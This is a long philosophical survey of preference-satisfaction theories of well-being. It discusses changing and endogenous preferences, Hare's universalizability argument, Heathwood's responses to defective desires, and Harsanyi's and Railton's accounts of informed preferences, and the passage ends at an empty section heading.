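# Preference-satisfaction theories of value and the problem of changing and shaped preferences

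## What preference-satisfaction theories say, and how preferences change

A preference-satisfaction theory of well-being holds that a person's life goes well for them to the extent that they get what they prefer, whatever that is. The theory has been popular among economists and philosophers since the middle of the twentieth century, but its defenders have always known that changing preferences pose a problem for it. Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher and early advocate of the theory, said its fundamental difficulty is that "desires change over time".

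Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, describes someone who wants for years to go skydiving on their fortieth birthday. Their interests shift as the day approaches, and by that morning they are strongly averse to jumping. Most people will think it better for this person not to jump, however long and badly they used to want to. But if they would then regret not jumping for years, perhaps it would be better for them to force themselves to jump. If what is good for people is what they prefer, which of the skydiver's past, present and future preferences about the jump determines what is good for them?

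A change in preferences poses a problem only when preferences held at different times conflict about the same thing. A person who wants a different dinner each night is best off getting one, and every theory can account for that.

### Preferences, desires and satisfaction

A preference ranks one state of affairs above another, as when someone prefers living by the sea to living in a city. A desire is an attitude of some strength for or against a single state of affairs. Fehige and Wessels (1998) note in *Preferences* that philosophers now often use "prefer" with just one object, like "want". One of the principles they list for linking desire to preference is that a person wants something to be so if and only if they prefer its being so to its not being so.

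The strength of a preference is harder to determine. Some philosophers explain a desire by feelings, such as longing or pleasure at the thought of its object. Others explain it as a readiness to try to get that object. These accounts can rank the strength of preferences differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, an entry on the Oxford moral philosopher who did most to develop the utilitarian form of the theory, compares a person who feels like doing something but fails to do it for no compelling reason with a person who does it without any conscious wish to. There may be no answer to the question of which person has the stronger preference.

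Most theorists count only desires for things wanted for their own sake. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a skiing trip. She cancels the trip and the snow falls anyway, so she gets what she wanted but is no better off for it.

In these theories, a preference is satisfied when the thing preferred actually obtains, whether or not the person ever learns of it. In ordinary speech, by contrast, "satisfaction" names a feeling. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, gives the example of someone who wants the rhino to survive as a species. If hunters kill the last rhinos, that preference is frustrated as soon as the rhinos die, even if the person never finds out and their conscious life is unchanged. Similarly, a husband who badly wants a faithful wife, and wrongly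 believes he has one, may feel content even though his preference is unmet.

This is the main difference from hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life better. A hedonist would have little objection to a machine that fed someone pleasant illusions, but the machine would leave most of that person's desires about the outside world unsatisfied. Some desire theorists think the standard definition is too broad, and count a satisfied desire only if the person is aware that it has been satisfied. They then have to accept that the husband is not harmed by the affair he never discovers, at least if it affects nothing else he cares about.

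A theorist can also assess a whole life either by adding up all the satisfactions and frustrations in it, each weighted by strength, or by asking which life, taken as a whole, the person most wants to lead. Heathwood points out that the two methods can produce different results, because a person may prefer a life that contains less preference satisfaction. Asking about whole lives does not solve the skydiver's problem, since people also change their minds about what sort of life they want.

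### One person's good and everyone's

The account so far concerns only what is good for one person. Heathwood distinguishes this from what makes the world better and from what people ought to do, though the three are easily confused. For example, a wicked person may be very well off without the world being better for it, and a morally admirable life may not benefit the person who lives it.

Classical utilitarianism combines three claims: people ought to make the world as good as they can, the world gets better just when the creatures in it get better off, and creatures get better off just when they have more pleasure on balance. Preference utilitarianism keeps the first two claims and replaces pleasure with preference satisfaction in the third. On this view, the right act is the one that produces the most preference satisfaction, summed over everyone it affects.

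Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, works through a small case. A teacher would like to cycle to the office on a beautiful day, and two students who are already waiting there would like the teacher to arrive sooner, by car. Give the teacher's preference for cycling a strength of +4 and the students' preferences against it strengths of −3 and −2. The sum is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so the teacher ought to drive, even though neither student cares as much about the matter as the teacher does. (Hare argued that anyone who makes moral judgements consistently must end up reasoning in this way.)

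Someone can hold that getting what one prefers is what makes one's life go well, and still think that fairness, desert or rights limit what anyone may do to raise total well-being. Objections to the moral view therefore don't always apply to the theory of well-being. If a cruel person enjoys a victim's misery, an argument that this enjoyment is no moral reason to allow the misery does not refute the claim that the enjoyment is good for the cruel person.

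### Is the good thing the object or the satisfaction?

Suppose people want the rain forests to survive for the forests' own sake, and the forests do survive. Is the good thing the forests' survival, or people getting what they wanted? Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) draw this distinction in *Value Based on Preferences*, which McNaughton and Garrard (1996) describe in a review as essentially a dialogue. Jan Österberg defends the satisfaction interpretation, on which value lies in preferences being satisfied, while Wlodek Rabinowicz defends the object interpretation, on which value lies in the states of affairs that people prefer.

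The two authors trace their dispute to different pictures of moral thinking. A participant imagines being each person in turn and takes over that person's preferences. The object of a preference looks attractive to whoever has the preference, so the participant comes to value the living forest itself. A spectator stands back from everyone's projects and wishes people well, which does not require wanting what they want. McNaughton and Garrard find the argument from the spectator weak because, although detachment may remove one's personal idea of a good life, it does not show that lives go well through the satisfaction of desires rather than, say, the enjoyment of certain goods. They suggest that the satisfaction interpretation has a simpler source, which is that utilitarians care about how people fare, and some of them think that faring well consists in getting what one prefers.

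The choice between the interpretations seems to make little difference while preferences stay the same, because whenever people who want the forests get their way, there is both a forest and a satisfied preference. But suppose a campaign leaves nobody caring about forests, and loggers then cut them all down. On the satisfaction interpretation, nothing of value is lost (leaving aside the preferences of the animals that live there), whereas on the object interpretation something is, provided that before the campaign people wanted the forests to survive even if nobody cared about them any more. One objection, made in another comment in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, where the review appeared, is that the object interpretation can therefore recommend decidedly anti-utilitarian choices. McNaughton and Garrard go further and deny that it is a form of utilitarianism, since it could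 imply that there is value in a world without preferences.

Rabinowicz reaches this result by letting preferences in the actual world fix what is valuable in every possible world, much as one might let actual human eyesight fix what counts as green. This handles cases where people might have cared about other things. It seems to help much less when people really do come to care about other things, because the old and new preferences then both belong to the actual world, and choosing between them requires some other basis. Rønnow-Rasmussen makes the related point that an object theorist has to show that what is valuable will not vary as preferences change, and does not see how to show it.

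The same choice comes up for a single person's well-being. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, gives the example of Ronnie, who loves to dance. On the object view, dancing is good for Ronnie because Ronnie wants to dance. On what Van Weelden calls the combo view, the good thing is the combination of wanting to dance and dancing. The two views can agree fully about how well off Ronnie is. Van Weelden prefers the object view, arguing that it better captures the appeal of tying a person's good to their own attitudes, since Ronnie cares about the dancing itself.

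### When a preference is held, and what time it is about

To say exactly where a person's preferences clash, one needs to know when the person has each preference and what time it concerns. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) supplied the labels that philosophers still use. If the skydiver is cold at thirty and wants to be warm at that moment, that is a now-for-now preference. Wanting at thirty to jump at forty is a now-for-then preference. Wanting at forty not to jump at forty is a then-for-then preference from the standpoint of the thirty-year-old, because it is held at a later time and concerns that same time. Preferences can also concern the past. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of wishing today that one had not spent all one's money on the lottery yesterday, and the skydiver's regret at fifty is another. Heathwood calls that regret a then-for-now preference when it is viewed from the birthday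 itself.

In *Moral Thinking*, Hare counts only now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. On this view, the skydiver should stay on the ground, and neither the earlier longing nor the later regret counts. Hare secured the restriction by requiring that people always have an overriding present preference for satisfying these two kinds of preference as far as possible. *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory* (Hajdin 1990) remarks that this can easily look ad hoc. Hare was not wholly comfortable with the restriction either, and wrote in *Moral Thinking* that a full account "would assign weight to all preferences".

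Some conflicts between a person's preferences at different times are only apparent. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, imagines a diner who orders a huge meal and wants dessert after it, not realising that the appetite for dessert will be gone by then. If the diner wants dessert only on condition of still wanting it when it comes, then the diner does not now prefer a future in which it arrives unwanted, and there is no conflict. The skydiver's old ambition was presumably conditional in the same way. Other desires do not depend on whether the person will still have them later. Bricker also describes a man who achieves every goal he set in his youth and in old age looks back on it all with disgust. The young man would have called this life a success, but the old man considers it a waste, and neither judgement seems to have the authority to settle the matter alone.

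### Why people found the theory attractive

Despite these difficulties, the theory appeals to people partly because it respects each person's own point of view. Fehige and Wessels use the example of the cartoon sailor Popeye, who likes spinach, and Mary, who does not like it and has no other goal that eating it would serve. It would be odd to insist that Mary has a reason to eat spinach no matter what she wants. The philosopher Peter Railton made the general point that a person's good must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. He said any other idea of it would be "intolerably alienated". Heathwood supports this with a story about Henry, who reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is good in itself and dutifully learns a vast amount about insects. Henry does not care about any of it, never will, and has no use for it. Many readers will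 agree that he has gained nothing.

Economists were also drawn to the theory because they needed to measure welfare. Early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but they measured desire instead, using money. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated welfare as preference satisfaction. John Harsanyi's 1977 principle of preference autonomy holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for that person. On this approach, market choices reveal desires, and desires determine welfare. The theory also puts every good on one scale, whereas a list of separate goods leaves open how much friendship makes up for a loss of freedom.

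The case for measurability is weaker than it looks, because choices can show that a person ranks one thing above another but not, by themselves, how strong that person's wants are compared with someone else's. Preference utilitarians need that comparison before they can add anything up. Rabinowicz assigns the numbers to the teacher and the students but concedes that the common scale behind them is highly contentious. In Fehige and Wessels's collection, the philosopher John Broome argues that comparing people's good is incompatible with treating preferences as a mere ordering. Bricker uses numerical utilities throughout but calls the precision they suggest "somewhat bogus".

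### The assumption under strain

The respect and the measurement both presuppose that a person's preferences are fixed independently of whatever they are used to judge, but often they are not. Economists call a preference endogenous when the circumstances, policies or choices it is used to judge have produced or altered it. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviews models and evidence from experiments, anthropology and history, and concludes that the way a society organises its economy appears to shape its members' tastes and values. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* gives a formal example in which people's attitudes to risk depend on how much risk the market has exposed them to. If a market reform makes people bolder, and bolder people approve of the reform, it is unclear how much their approval counts in its favour.

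The same circularity arises for individuals. Bricker observes that a person deciding what to do is partly deciding who to become, so an instruction to do whatever best satisfies one's preferences over a lifetime depends on preferences that the act itself helps to create. Suppose that choosing act A would make someone prefer A, and choosing B would make them prefer B. Either choice would look right once made, so "do what you prefer" would not help them choose. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, describes a further problem. The theory apparently implies that a person should be neutral between satisfying an existing desire and replacing it with an equally strong one that gets satisfied instead.

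Philosophers and economists have responded in four main ways. Some accept every actual preference, whatever its origin, and count each by its strength. Others count only corrected preferences, those a person would have if they were informed, reasoned well and were free of specified distortions. A third group leaves preferences as they are and holds that there is reason to satisfy the ones people have, but no reason to create new ones in order to satisfy them, because doing so benefits no one. A fourth group denies that what is good for people depends only on their preferences. They hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whatever they prefer, even if their upbringing left them with no desire for either.

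## The view that every actual preference counts by its strength

The simplest response to changing and shaped preferences is to count them all by their strength, including misinformed or cruel ones. Heathwood remarks that philosophers seldom defend the theory in this unrestricted form, but it has more in its favor than that suggests.

### Why leave nothing out

Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, first imagines a universe of stars and empty planets, where nothing seems to matter because nobody cares about anything. If Chris exists and thinks that only building domino towers matters, then in some sense it is right for Chris to build them. Tomasik then adds Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers and who cares about this twice as strongly as Chris cares about building them. Tomasik gives Dorothy's view twice the weight of Chris's, so Chris should not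 build the towers. Extending this reasoning to any number of people leads to preference utilitarianism.

Filtering preferences requires a standard for deciding which ones deserve to count. In this small universe, the standard could rest only on what Chris and Dorothy care about, and dismissing domino towers as pointless would bring in a value that neither of them holds. Heathwood makes the related point that full information would not always remove desires that seem base or pointless, and that excluding them because of what they are for assumes that some things are good or bad to get regardless of what people want.

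There is also an argument from respect. Tomasik would like others to satisfy his preferences, which is not always the same as making him happier, and regards doing likewise for them as an application of the Golden Rule. (He still ends up leaning towards counting what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.)

The story of Chris and Dorothy is not enough to establish preference utilitarianism. Someone could agree that nothing matters unless somebody cares about it and still think that the two should take turns or toss a coin. Hare tried to rule this out by showing that anyone who makes moral judgements sincerely and rationally must weigh preferences by their strength.

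### Hare's argument

Hare held that to say someone ought to do something is to prescribe it, and that a moral prescription applies to every situation of exactly the same kind, whoever is in each role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from his *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B can decide to have A locked up. But if B says that this *ought* to happen, B is also prescribing that C lock up B, which B is unlikely to accept. The argument applies even if B has no debts, because B would still have to accept going to prison if B were in A's position.

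*Moral Thinking* turns this into a method for weighing preferences. Rabinowicz explains the method with the example of a teacher who wants to cycle (+4) and two waiting students, John and Mary, who don't want the teacher to cycle (−3 and −2).

The teacher asks, "Ought I to cycle?" The answer has to hold whoever is in which role, so the teacher must consider the actual situation and two imagined ones, one in John's place and the other in Mary's. Being in John's place means having his body, character, beliefs and desires as well as his seat in the waiting room. In John's place, the teacher would oppose the cycling with a strength of 3, and in Mary's place with a strength of 2.

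The next step relies on a principle that the philosopher Allan Gibbard named Conditional Reflection. Under this principle, if I fully know what I would prefer in some imagined situation, I must now have a preference about that situation with the same direction and strength. Hare thought this was part of what the word "I" means, because thinking of the person in that situation as me already involves siding with that person's preferences. The teacher therefore ends up with all three preferences, +4, −3 and −2.

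The conflict between three people is now a conflict among the teacher's own preferences, which the teacher has only to balance. Hare compares this to a person deciding whether to move their own bicycle to make room for their own car, weighing the bother of moving it against the bother of not being able to park. The teacher's preferences sum to −1, so the teacher ought to drive.

If this argument works, it leaves little room for filtering preferences. Being John includes having John's mistaken beliefs, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is hard to see how Hare's framework could justify disregarding uninformed preferences. Hare was not consistent about this, since he was also drawn to Brandt's idea that a rational person follows the preferences they would have after full exposure to logic and the facts.

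### The missing conflict

Rabinowicz credits G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson with noticing a gap in the last step. The teacher's three preferences are about three different situations. Cycling today satisfies the preference about the actual situation and does not frustrate the other two, which concern imagined situations where the teacher is John or Mary. The teacher's preferences therefore don't need to be balanced against each other, unlike the car owner's two wishes, which conflict because they are about the same bicycle on the same afternoon.

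Hare can also appeal to his requirement that a moral prescription be the same for all three situations. He suggests taking one preference, extending it to the other situations, and checking whether it outweighs the preferences there. This works with a single student. The teacher's +4, extended to John's situation, outweighs John's −3, and John's preference would have prevailed if it had been stronger. With two students the method goes wrong. The +4 outweighs the −3 in John's situation and the −2 in Mary's, but it is never compared with both at once. The teacher may therefore conclude that cycling is right, although the preferences add up to −1 against it.

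Persson's repair is to have the teacher pretend not to know which of the three situations is actual. If each has a probability of one third, the expected satisfaction from cycling is (4 − 3 − 2)/3 = −1/3, and the teacher should drive. This method gives the utilitarian answer for any number of people, but Persson himself points out a problem with it. Hare wanted to base ethics on rational thinking, which uses all the relevant information, and the method has the teacher ignore something the teacher knows. Rabinowicz sums up the problem as "pretence in, pretence out", meaning that people have no reason to accept for real a conclusion drawn from premises they only pretend to accept. Hare did not adopt the repair.

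Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to do without the pretence. Their teacher looks for a single value x to replace all three preferences while changing them as little as possible. If the size of the change is ordinary Euclidean distance, x must minimise (x − 4)² + (x + 3)² + (x + 2)², and the answer is the average, −1/3. But suppose that the preferences are +6, 0 and −3. Their average is +1, which favours the action, but if one adds up the absolute differences instead of their squares, the best x is the middle value, 0, however much stronger the +6 becomes. So the argument supports utilitarianism only if squaring is the right way to measure change. Rabinowicz finds this puzzling, because squaring penalises large departures from any one person's preference, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians do not share.

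Daniel Elstein suggested another repair to Rabinowicz, in which the teacher immediately turns each preference into a moral consideration. The wish to cycle becomes a consideration in favour of cycling in all three situations, and the students' preferences become considerations against it in all three. These considerations do conflict, and they balance to −1. Rabinowicz thinks this is closer to Hare but does not know what entitles the teacher to turn preferences into moral considerations. I think this is the most serious difficulty, because anyone who grants that every preference is a moral consideration has already granted much of what Hare set out to prove.

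Zeno Vendler, another of Hare's critics, thought there was no gap. He held that imagining being John means imagining the actual situation from John's side, so all the preferences concern one situation and do conflict. Rabinowicz replies that this removes the reason for adopting John's preference. Conditional Reflection is plausible because people care about what happens to *them*, but seeing the morning from John's side does not involve anything happening to the teacher.

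### The sadist's preference

Conditional Reflection also faces a more direct objection. If I were a sadist, I would want to cause pain. Knowing this does not make me now want to get to cause pain in the imagined case where I am a sadist. The principle is much more convincing for examples like Hare's, where someone is being mistreated and hates it. If I imagine being that person, I do want the mistreatment to stop.

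Rabinowicz concludes that the principle needs at least some qualification, and that it may be a requirement of rationality for well-integrated people rather than a truth about the word "I". The teacher's case is unaffected, because nothing is wrong with the students' preferences. But a qualification that sets aside corrupted preferences excludes some preferences, so someone who uses Hare's argument to show that every preference counts cannot adopt it. That person could insist that fairness requires taking on the sadist's preference along with everyone else's, but this is a substantive moral claim, and Hare had hoped to rely only on logic and the facts.

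### Wanting what is bad for you

None of this affects the theory of well-being, whose difficulty is that people often want things that are bad for them. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that an unfiltered theory can accept this. He defends the version that adds up a life's satisfactions and frustrations, weighted by strength, and counts only desires for things wanted for their own sake. (He counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when its object obtains.)

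Suppose a thirsty hiker wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Heathwood separates the question of whether the drink is good in itself for the hiker from the question of whether it is good for the hiker all things considered. The drink is good in itself because, of two short stretches of life that both end before any sickness begins, one with a quenched thirst is clearly better than one with a parched throat. Whether drinking is good all things considered depends on the rest of the hiker's life. If the thirst has a strength of 5 and the illness would frustrate desires with a total strength of 30, then drinking comes to −25 and going thirsty to −5. The theory therefore implies that the hiker should not drink, and it uses only desires that the hiker actually has or will have.

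The same goes for someone who knows they need dental work but cannot face the drill. Skipping the appointment will lead to toothache and a good deal of frustration. But if they were going to die right after the appointment whether or not they went, it would be better for them to spend the time on something they enjoy. This suggests that the desire to avoid the drill is not bad in itself. Another advantage of this reply is that it does not rely on the guess that a better-informed person would lose the harmful desire.

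Some desires seem bad or worthless even when satisfying them causes no frustration later. Heathwood takes one example from Fred Feldman, of a terrorist who hates children, wants nothing more than to see them suffer, and succeeds. Another is John Rawls's man who wants only to count blades of grass. Heathwood accepts that both are doing well, though not that the terrorist's success is a good thing. Part of what makes the case maddening is that such a horrible person is well off, and a theory that denied this could not explain the injustice. The grass counter's life lacks excellence, but stopping him would probably harm him.

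I find this reply convincing about the terrorist but less so about the grass counter. Heathwood has to say that we think poorly of the grass counter's life because it lacks something other than well-being, such as excellence or dignity. But most parents would not want such a life for their child, and they would say this was for the child's own sake, which is normally how people talk about well-being. Heathwood can answer that parents want more for their children than well-being, but it is hard to see what could settle whether that is right.

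The oddest case is the desire to be badly off. Someone who feels guilty about past crimes takes a dull and exhausting job as a punishment. Heathwood says that satisfying this desire is good in itself for them, but that the daily misery must outweigh it, since otherwise they would not be badly off. Such desires can lead to paradox. Suppose a person has two frustrated desires of strength 3 and a desire of strength 10 that their welfare be negative. If the strong desire is satisfied, their welfare is +4, which is positive, so the desire is not satisfied. If it is frustrated, their welfare is −16, which is negative, so the desire is satisfied. Heathwood replies that everyone faces this problem, because the same paradox arises, without any theory of well-being, when a person's only desire is that none of their desires be satisfied.

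Heathwood nevertheless thinks this simple theory is probably false, for a different reason. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger recovers, but the two never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better.

### Attraction and choice

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, adds a restriction of another kind. He borrows a case from Justin Gosling, who is longing to go for a walk when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance asking for company. Gosling goes to see the acquaintance, with a sinking heart. He must have wanted to go in one sense, since he freely chose to, but in another sense he didn't want to at all. Heathwood calls the first kind of wanting behavioural, which is being disposed to try to get something.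 The second kind is genuine attraction, in which the thing appeals to the person. On Heathwood's view, only attraction counts towards well-being, and the strength of a desire is the strength of the attraction.

Suppose a smoker who is quitting craves cigarettes almost constantly for a month and refuses every one. Judged by his choices, he got what he most wanted at every moment, yet he would call it a terrible month. If he then died of an unrelated aneurysm, he would have been better off smoking. In another example, Lois overhears museum visitors saying how awful it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and agrees. If the strength of a desire is how much someone would give up to satisfy it, Lois has acquired a very strong desire not to be eaten by one, which is already satisfied. But she is no better off than if she had never thought about it. On the new theory, the smoker's cravings count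 and his resolve does not, and Lois's calm preference counts for little or nothing. Heathwood treats acts of self-sacrifice in much the same way.

He counts desires that are uninformed, altruistic, moral or not autonomous, as long as the person feels some attraction to what they want. He does not regard this condition as a filter on what people may want or how they came to want it. He even doubts the usual rule that only things wanted for their own sake count. A father who longs to see top marks on his son's report card may want them only for what they lead to, but getting them still seems good for him.

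With this restriction, however, economists can no longer infer the strength of the relevant desires from people's choices, so the theory loses much of what made it useful to them. Heathwood admits that this makes well-being harder to measure, but replies that ease of measurement is not evidence that a theory is true. He also accepts that nothing could be good or bad for a being that pursued goals without finding anything appealing. Such a being might play excellent chess, as IBM's computer Deep Blue did, but it would not benefit from winning.

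This also makes Heathwood's theory harder to combine with Hare's argument. For Hare, preferring something and prescribing it are essentially the same, which ties preference to the will. Suppose Mary feels no eagerness for the teacher to arrive and wants a prompt start only because she thinks meetings should begin on time. Hare's method would still count her preference as −2, but on Heathwood's theory her well-being might not be at stake. Someone who says every preference counts therefore has to say which kind of preference they mean.

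### What the view has to accept

If neither the origin nor the content of a desire matters, then a desire for a gadget that came from a television advertisement counts like any other, provided the buyer still wants the gadget when it arrives. Heathwood accepts this and calls it the anti-paternalist answer. It also seems to follow that someone who wants very little because of poverty, and gets what they want, is doing well.

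The view also implies that people can benefit from acquiring new desires, if those desires are then satisfied. Heathwood gives the example of introducing a friend to a hobby they come to love. He says the harmless addictive drug in Parfit's example would also benefit its user, if the user finds the drug appealing.

In the utilitarian version, cruel preferences count toward the total like any others. If a victim's preference not to be hurt has a strength of 100, then the preferences of a thousand spectators to watch, each with a strength of 0.2, together outweigh it, unless the act has other bad effects.

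Counting by strength also leaves open whether a preference should count for more the longer someone has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that it would seem arbitrary to count a preference twice when two people have it for a day, but only once when one person has it for two days. If duration counts, an ambition someone held for decades but has since given up could outweigh what they want now.

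Counting every actual preference gives no clear answer when a person would come to prefer whichever option they chose, because their actual preferences then depend on the choice.

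## The view that only informed and rational preferences count

People who regret getting what they wanted often say they didn't know what it would be like. This suggests counting only the preferences a person would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. John Stuart Mill proposed a similar test, on which the better of two options is the one that someone fully acquainted with both prefers. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Henry Sidgwick, Brandt, Rawls and Hare among the many philosophers who have since developed or endorsed some version of the idea.

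### True preferences

The economist John Harsanyi gave one of the best-known statements of this view in a chapter of Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). His principle of preference autonomy makes people's own preferences the ultimate test of what is good for them. But he also thinks it would be absurd to say that we are as morally obliged to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. Hedonists can easily distinguish the two by calling a want irrational when its object cannot produce pleasure. Someone who accepts preference autonomy has no such outside standard and has to find the difference within each person's own preferences.

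Harsanyi distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. A person's manifest preferences are those their behaviour shows, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or a passing strong emotion. Their true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. When we say that someone wants what is bad for them, we mean that their manifest preference conflicts with their true one. Harsanyi would have utilitarians add up only true preferences, and would leave out malicious ones even when they are true.

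Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, a later paper that renames true preferences "informed preferences", gives an example. Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment and medicine B would do almost nothing for him, but he thinks B is the best and prefers it. If he knew the medical facts, he would prefer A, but his aim would still be to get well.

Ron's case does little to show that corrected preferences are a better standard than actual ones. He wants the medicine only as a means to getting well, so a theory that counts actual desires for things wanted for their own sake also implies that he should take A. The two theories differ more when someone wants a thing for its own sake but has a false picture of it. Sobel imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage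 would be doomed. Heathwood's theory counts uninformed desires as long as the person feels genuine attraction to what they want, so it implies that marrying is good in itself for her but that the misery to come outweighs this good. The corrected view implies that marrying is not good in itself for her, because she would not want it if she knew what it would be like.

### Brandt's test and the informed adviser

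Brandt proposed a psychological test for desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, and a desire is rational if it survives. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, these are the facts available through the scientific theories and methods of the person's day, and the person must take them in while alert and without doubting them. One question in the notes is why Brandt stops at what science has currently established. A desire that depends on an undiscovered error could pass the test and still be a mistake.

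The test sets no limits on what people may want, which fits well with preference autonomy. But Harsanyi objects that it gives the wrong result for a drug addict whose craving survives any amount of reflection on the facts. The test still counts the craving as rational, even if the addict has concluded that life would be much better without the drug. Harsanyi asks why the addict should let a psychological procedure overrule their own rational judgement, and why they shouldn't try medication or hypnosis next. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes the related objection that the test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which is different from separating rational desires from irrational ones.

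In Harsanyi's own theory, the addict's considered judgement determines which preference is informed. An addict who weighs the facts, resolves to quit and seeks medical help has an informed preference to quit, however often they give in to the craving. A dying patient who decides with equal care to keep taking addictive painkillers has an informed preference to continue. Heathwood's attraction theory gives nearly the opposite result for the addict, since it counts the cravings towards well-being but not the resolve.

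Another problem is that an informed person may want things that would not suit the uninformed person. Railton points out that someone who knew everything would want no more information, though the actual person might benefit from learning a good deal. He therefore makes the informed self an adviser. If A is the actual person and A+ is the same person with full information and flawless reasoning about means and ends, the question is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's condition and circumstances.

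Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make this worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed and rational version of Lonnie, knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids. Taking everything into account, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids, so they are good for him.

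Harsanyi deals with a similar case by describing the options more fully. James Griffin, another defender of informed desires, imagined a person who dislikes caviar but would love it after training their palate. It would be silly to conclude that a plate of caviar tonight will benefit this person. Harsanyi says the person's informed preference is for caviar eaten with a trained palate, and that they have no informed liking for caviar eaten without one.

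### Why correct preferences at all?

If a person's preferences determine what is good for them, it is not obvious why anyone should correct those preferences first. The philosopher David Enoch, whose argument Sobel sets out and answers, compares correcting preferences to changing a watch's battery. We change the battery because we want the watch to show the right time, which doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, we would have no reason, or at least not this one, to change the battery. Enoch concludes that people who correct preferences either believe in an independent truth about what is good for a person or are adjusting their theory to get the answers they want.

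Sobel replies that the correction does aim at an independent truth, but a truth about the options, not about their value. On his view, people who want something under a false impression of it do not, in a sense, really want that thing. He compares correction to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might vary the order of the flavours and have the taster clear their palate between samples. They can do this without knowing which flavour the taster will prefer or believing that one flavour is the right one to like.

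This is a good reason for giving people accurate information about their options, including what each would feel like. It less clearly justifies the rest of Harsanyi's list. An angry person may know exactly what revenge would be like and still want it, so requiring calm does more than correct their understanding of the option. Sobel's reply also doesn't settle which preferences should count if two equally well-informed versions of a person disagree.

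### Would a person's informed preferences agree?

Such disagreement matters because correcting preferences can solve the problem of changing preferences only if the corrected ones stay the same. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes someone considering marriage. If they marry, they will adopt exacting ideals of marriage, find that their own falls short, and prefer to be single. If they stay single, they will have less exacting standards and prefer to be married. Neither preference needs to involve a factual mistake. A fully informed person's preferences still depend on their character, which the choice will alter.

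Harsanyi argues that because correct information is the same for everyone, any differences between people's informed preferences must come from their innate drives, their experiences and the social influences on them. He thinks that people's experiences and social influences can differ quite a lot. The same should hold for one person in two possible lives. Correcting someone's preferences can remove the effects of ignorance, but it leaves much of the influence of upbringing and circumstances, which is one reason some theorists also require preferences to be autonomous.

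A defender can answer that full information includes information about one's own future attitudes. Suppose a bachelor who wants to marry learns that he would not want to be married once he had married. He may well think there is no point in marrying, which would remove the conflict. Bykvist accepts this reply for preferences that are conditional on their own persistence, where the person wants something only if they will still want it when they have it. Bricker gives the example of a diner who wants dessert only if he still has an appetite for it.

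But personal ideals are not conditional in this way. Someone who thinks marriage is sacred may want to be married whether or not they will go on caring about it. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy even in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy. Learning that he was likely to change would give him no reason to give up on honesty, and he would probably try to prevent the change. So where ideals are involved, more information may leave the conflict unchanged or even make it worse.

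Harsanyi tries to avoid the problem of preferences changing over time by counting only a person's present informed preferences. This gives a definite answer at any given moment, but the same person would have different present preferences if they had married than if they had stayed single. Harsanyi also considers Peter, who chooses to become a historian when he could have been a mathematician. He says Peter may have chosen wrongly if he misjudged how long his interest in history would last. That is plausible if Peter wants a career that he will continue to find satisfying. If he thinks historical scholarship is worth doing whether or not he still enjoys it, expecting to become bored need not change his mind.

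Someone could define a person's ideal preferences as those they would have if they knew all the facts about value and cared only about what is objectively desirable. This definition guarantees that every possible version of the person would agree. But Bykvist objects that ideal desires then "become an idle wheel", because what is good for the person is whatever is objectively desirable in their life, and the ideal preferences automatically follow it. They cannot even decide between two equally desirable lives, because the ideal self would be indifferent between them.

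Theorists can come close to this without intending to. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses Griffin's claim that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. If that is what makes a desire reasonable, saying that people benefit from satisfying their reasonable desires adds little to saying that they benefit from getting good things. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account has a similar difficulty with things that are good for a person in themselves, because it either is circular or cannot easily explain why it should have any authority over the actual person. Harsanyi's definition avoids the charge that preferences are an idle wheel in the theory, as long as "relevant information" means ordinary facts, but then nothing ensures that a person's informed preferences will agree.

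### Can one person know what every life is like?

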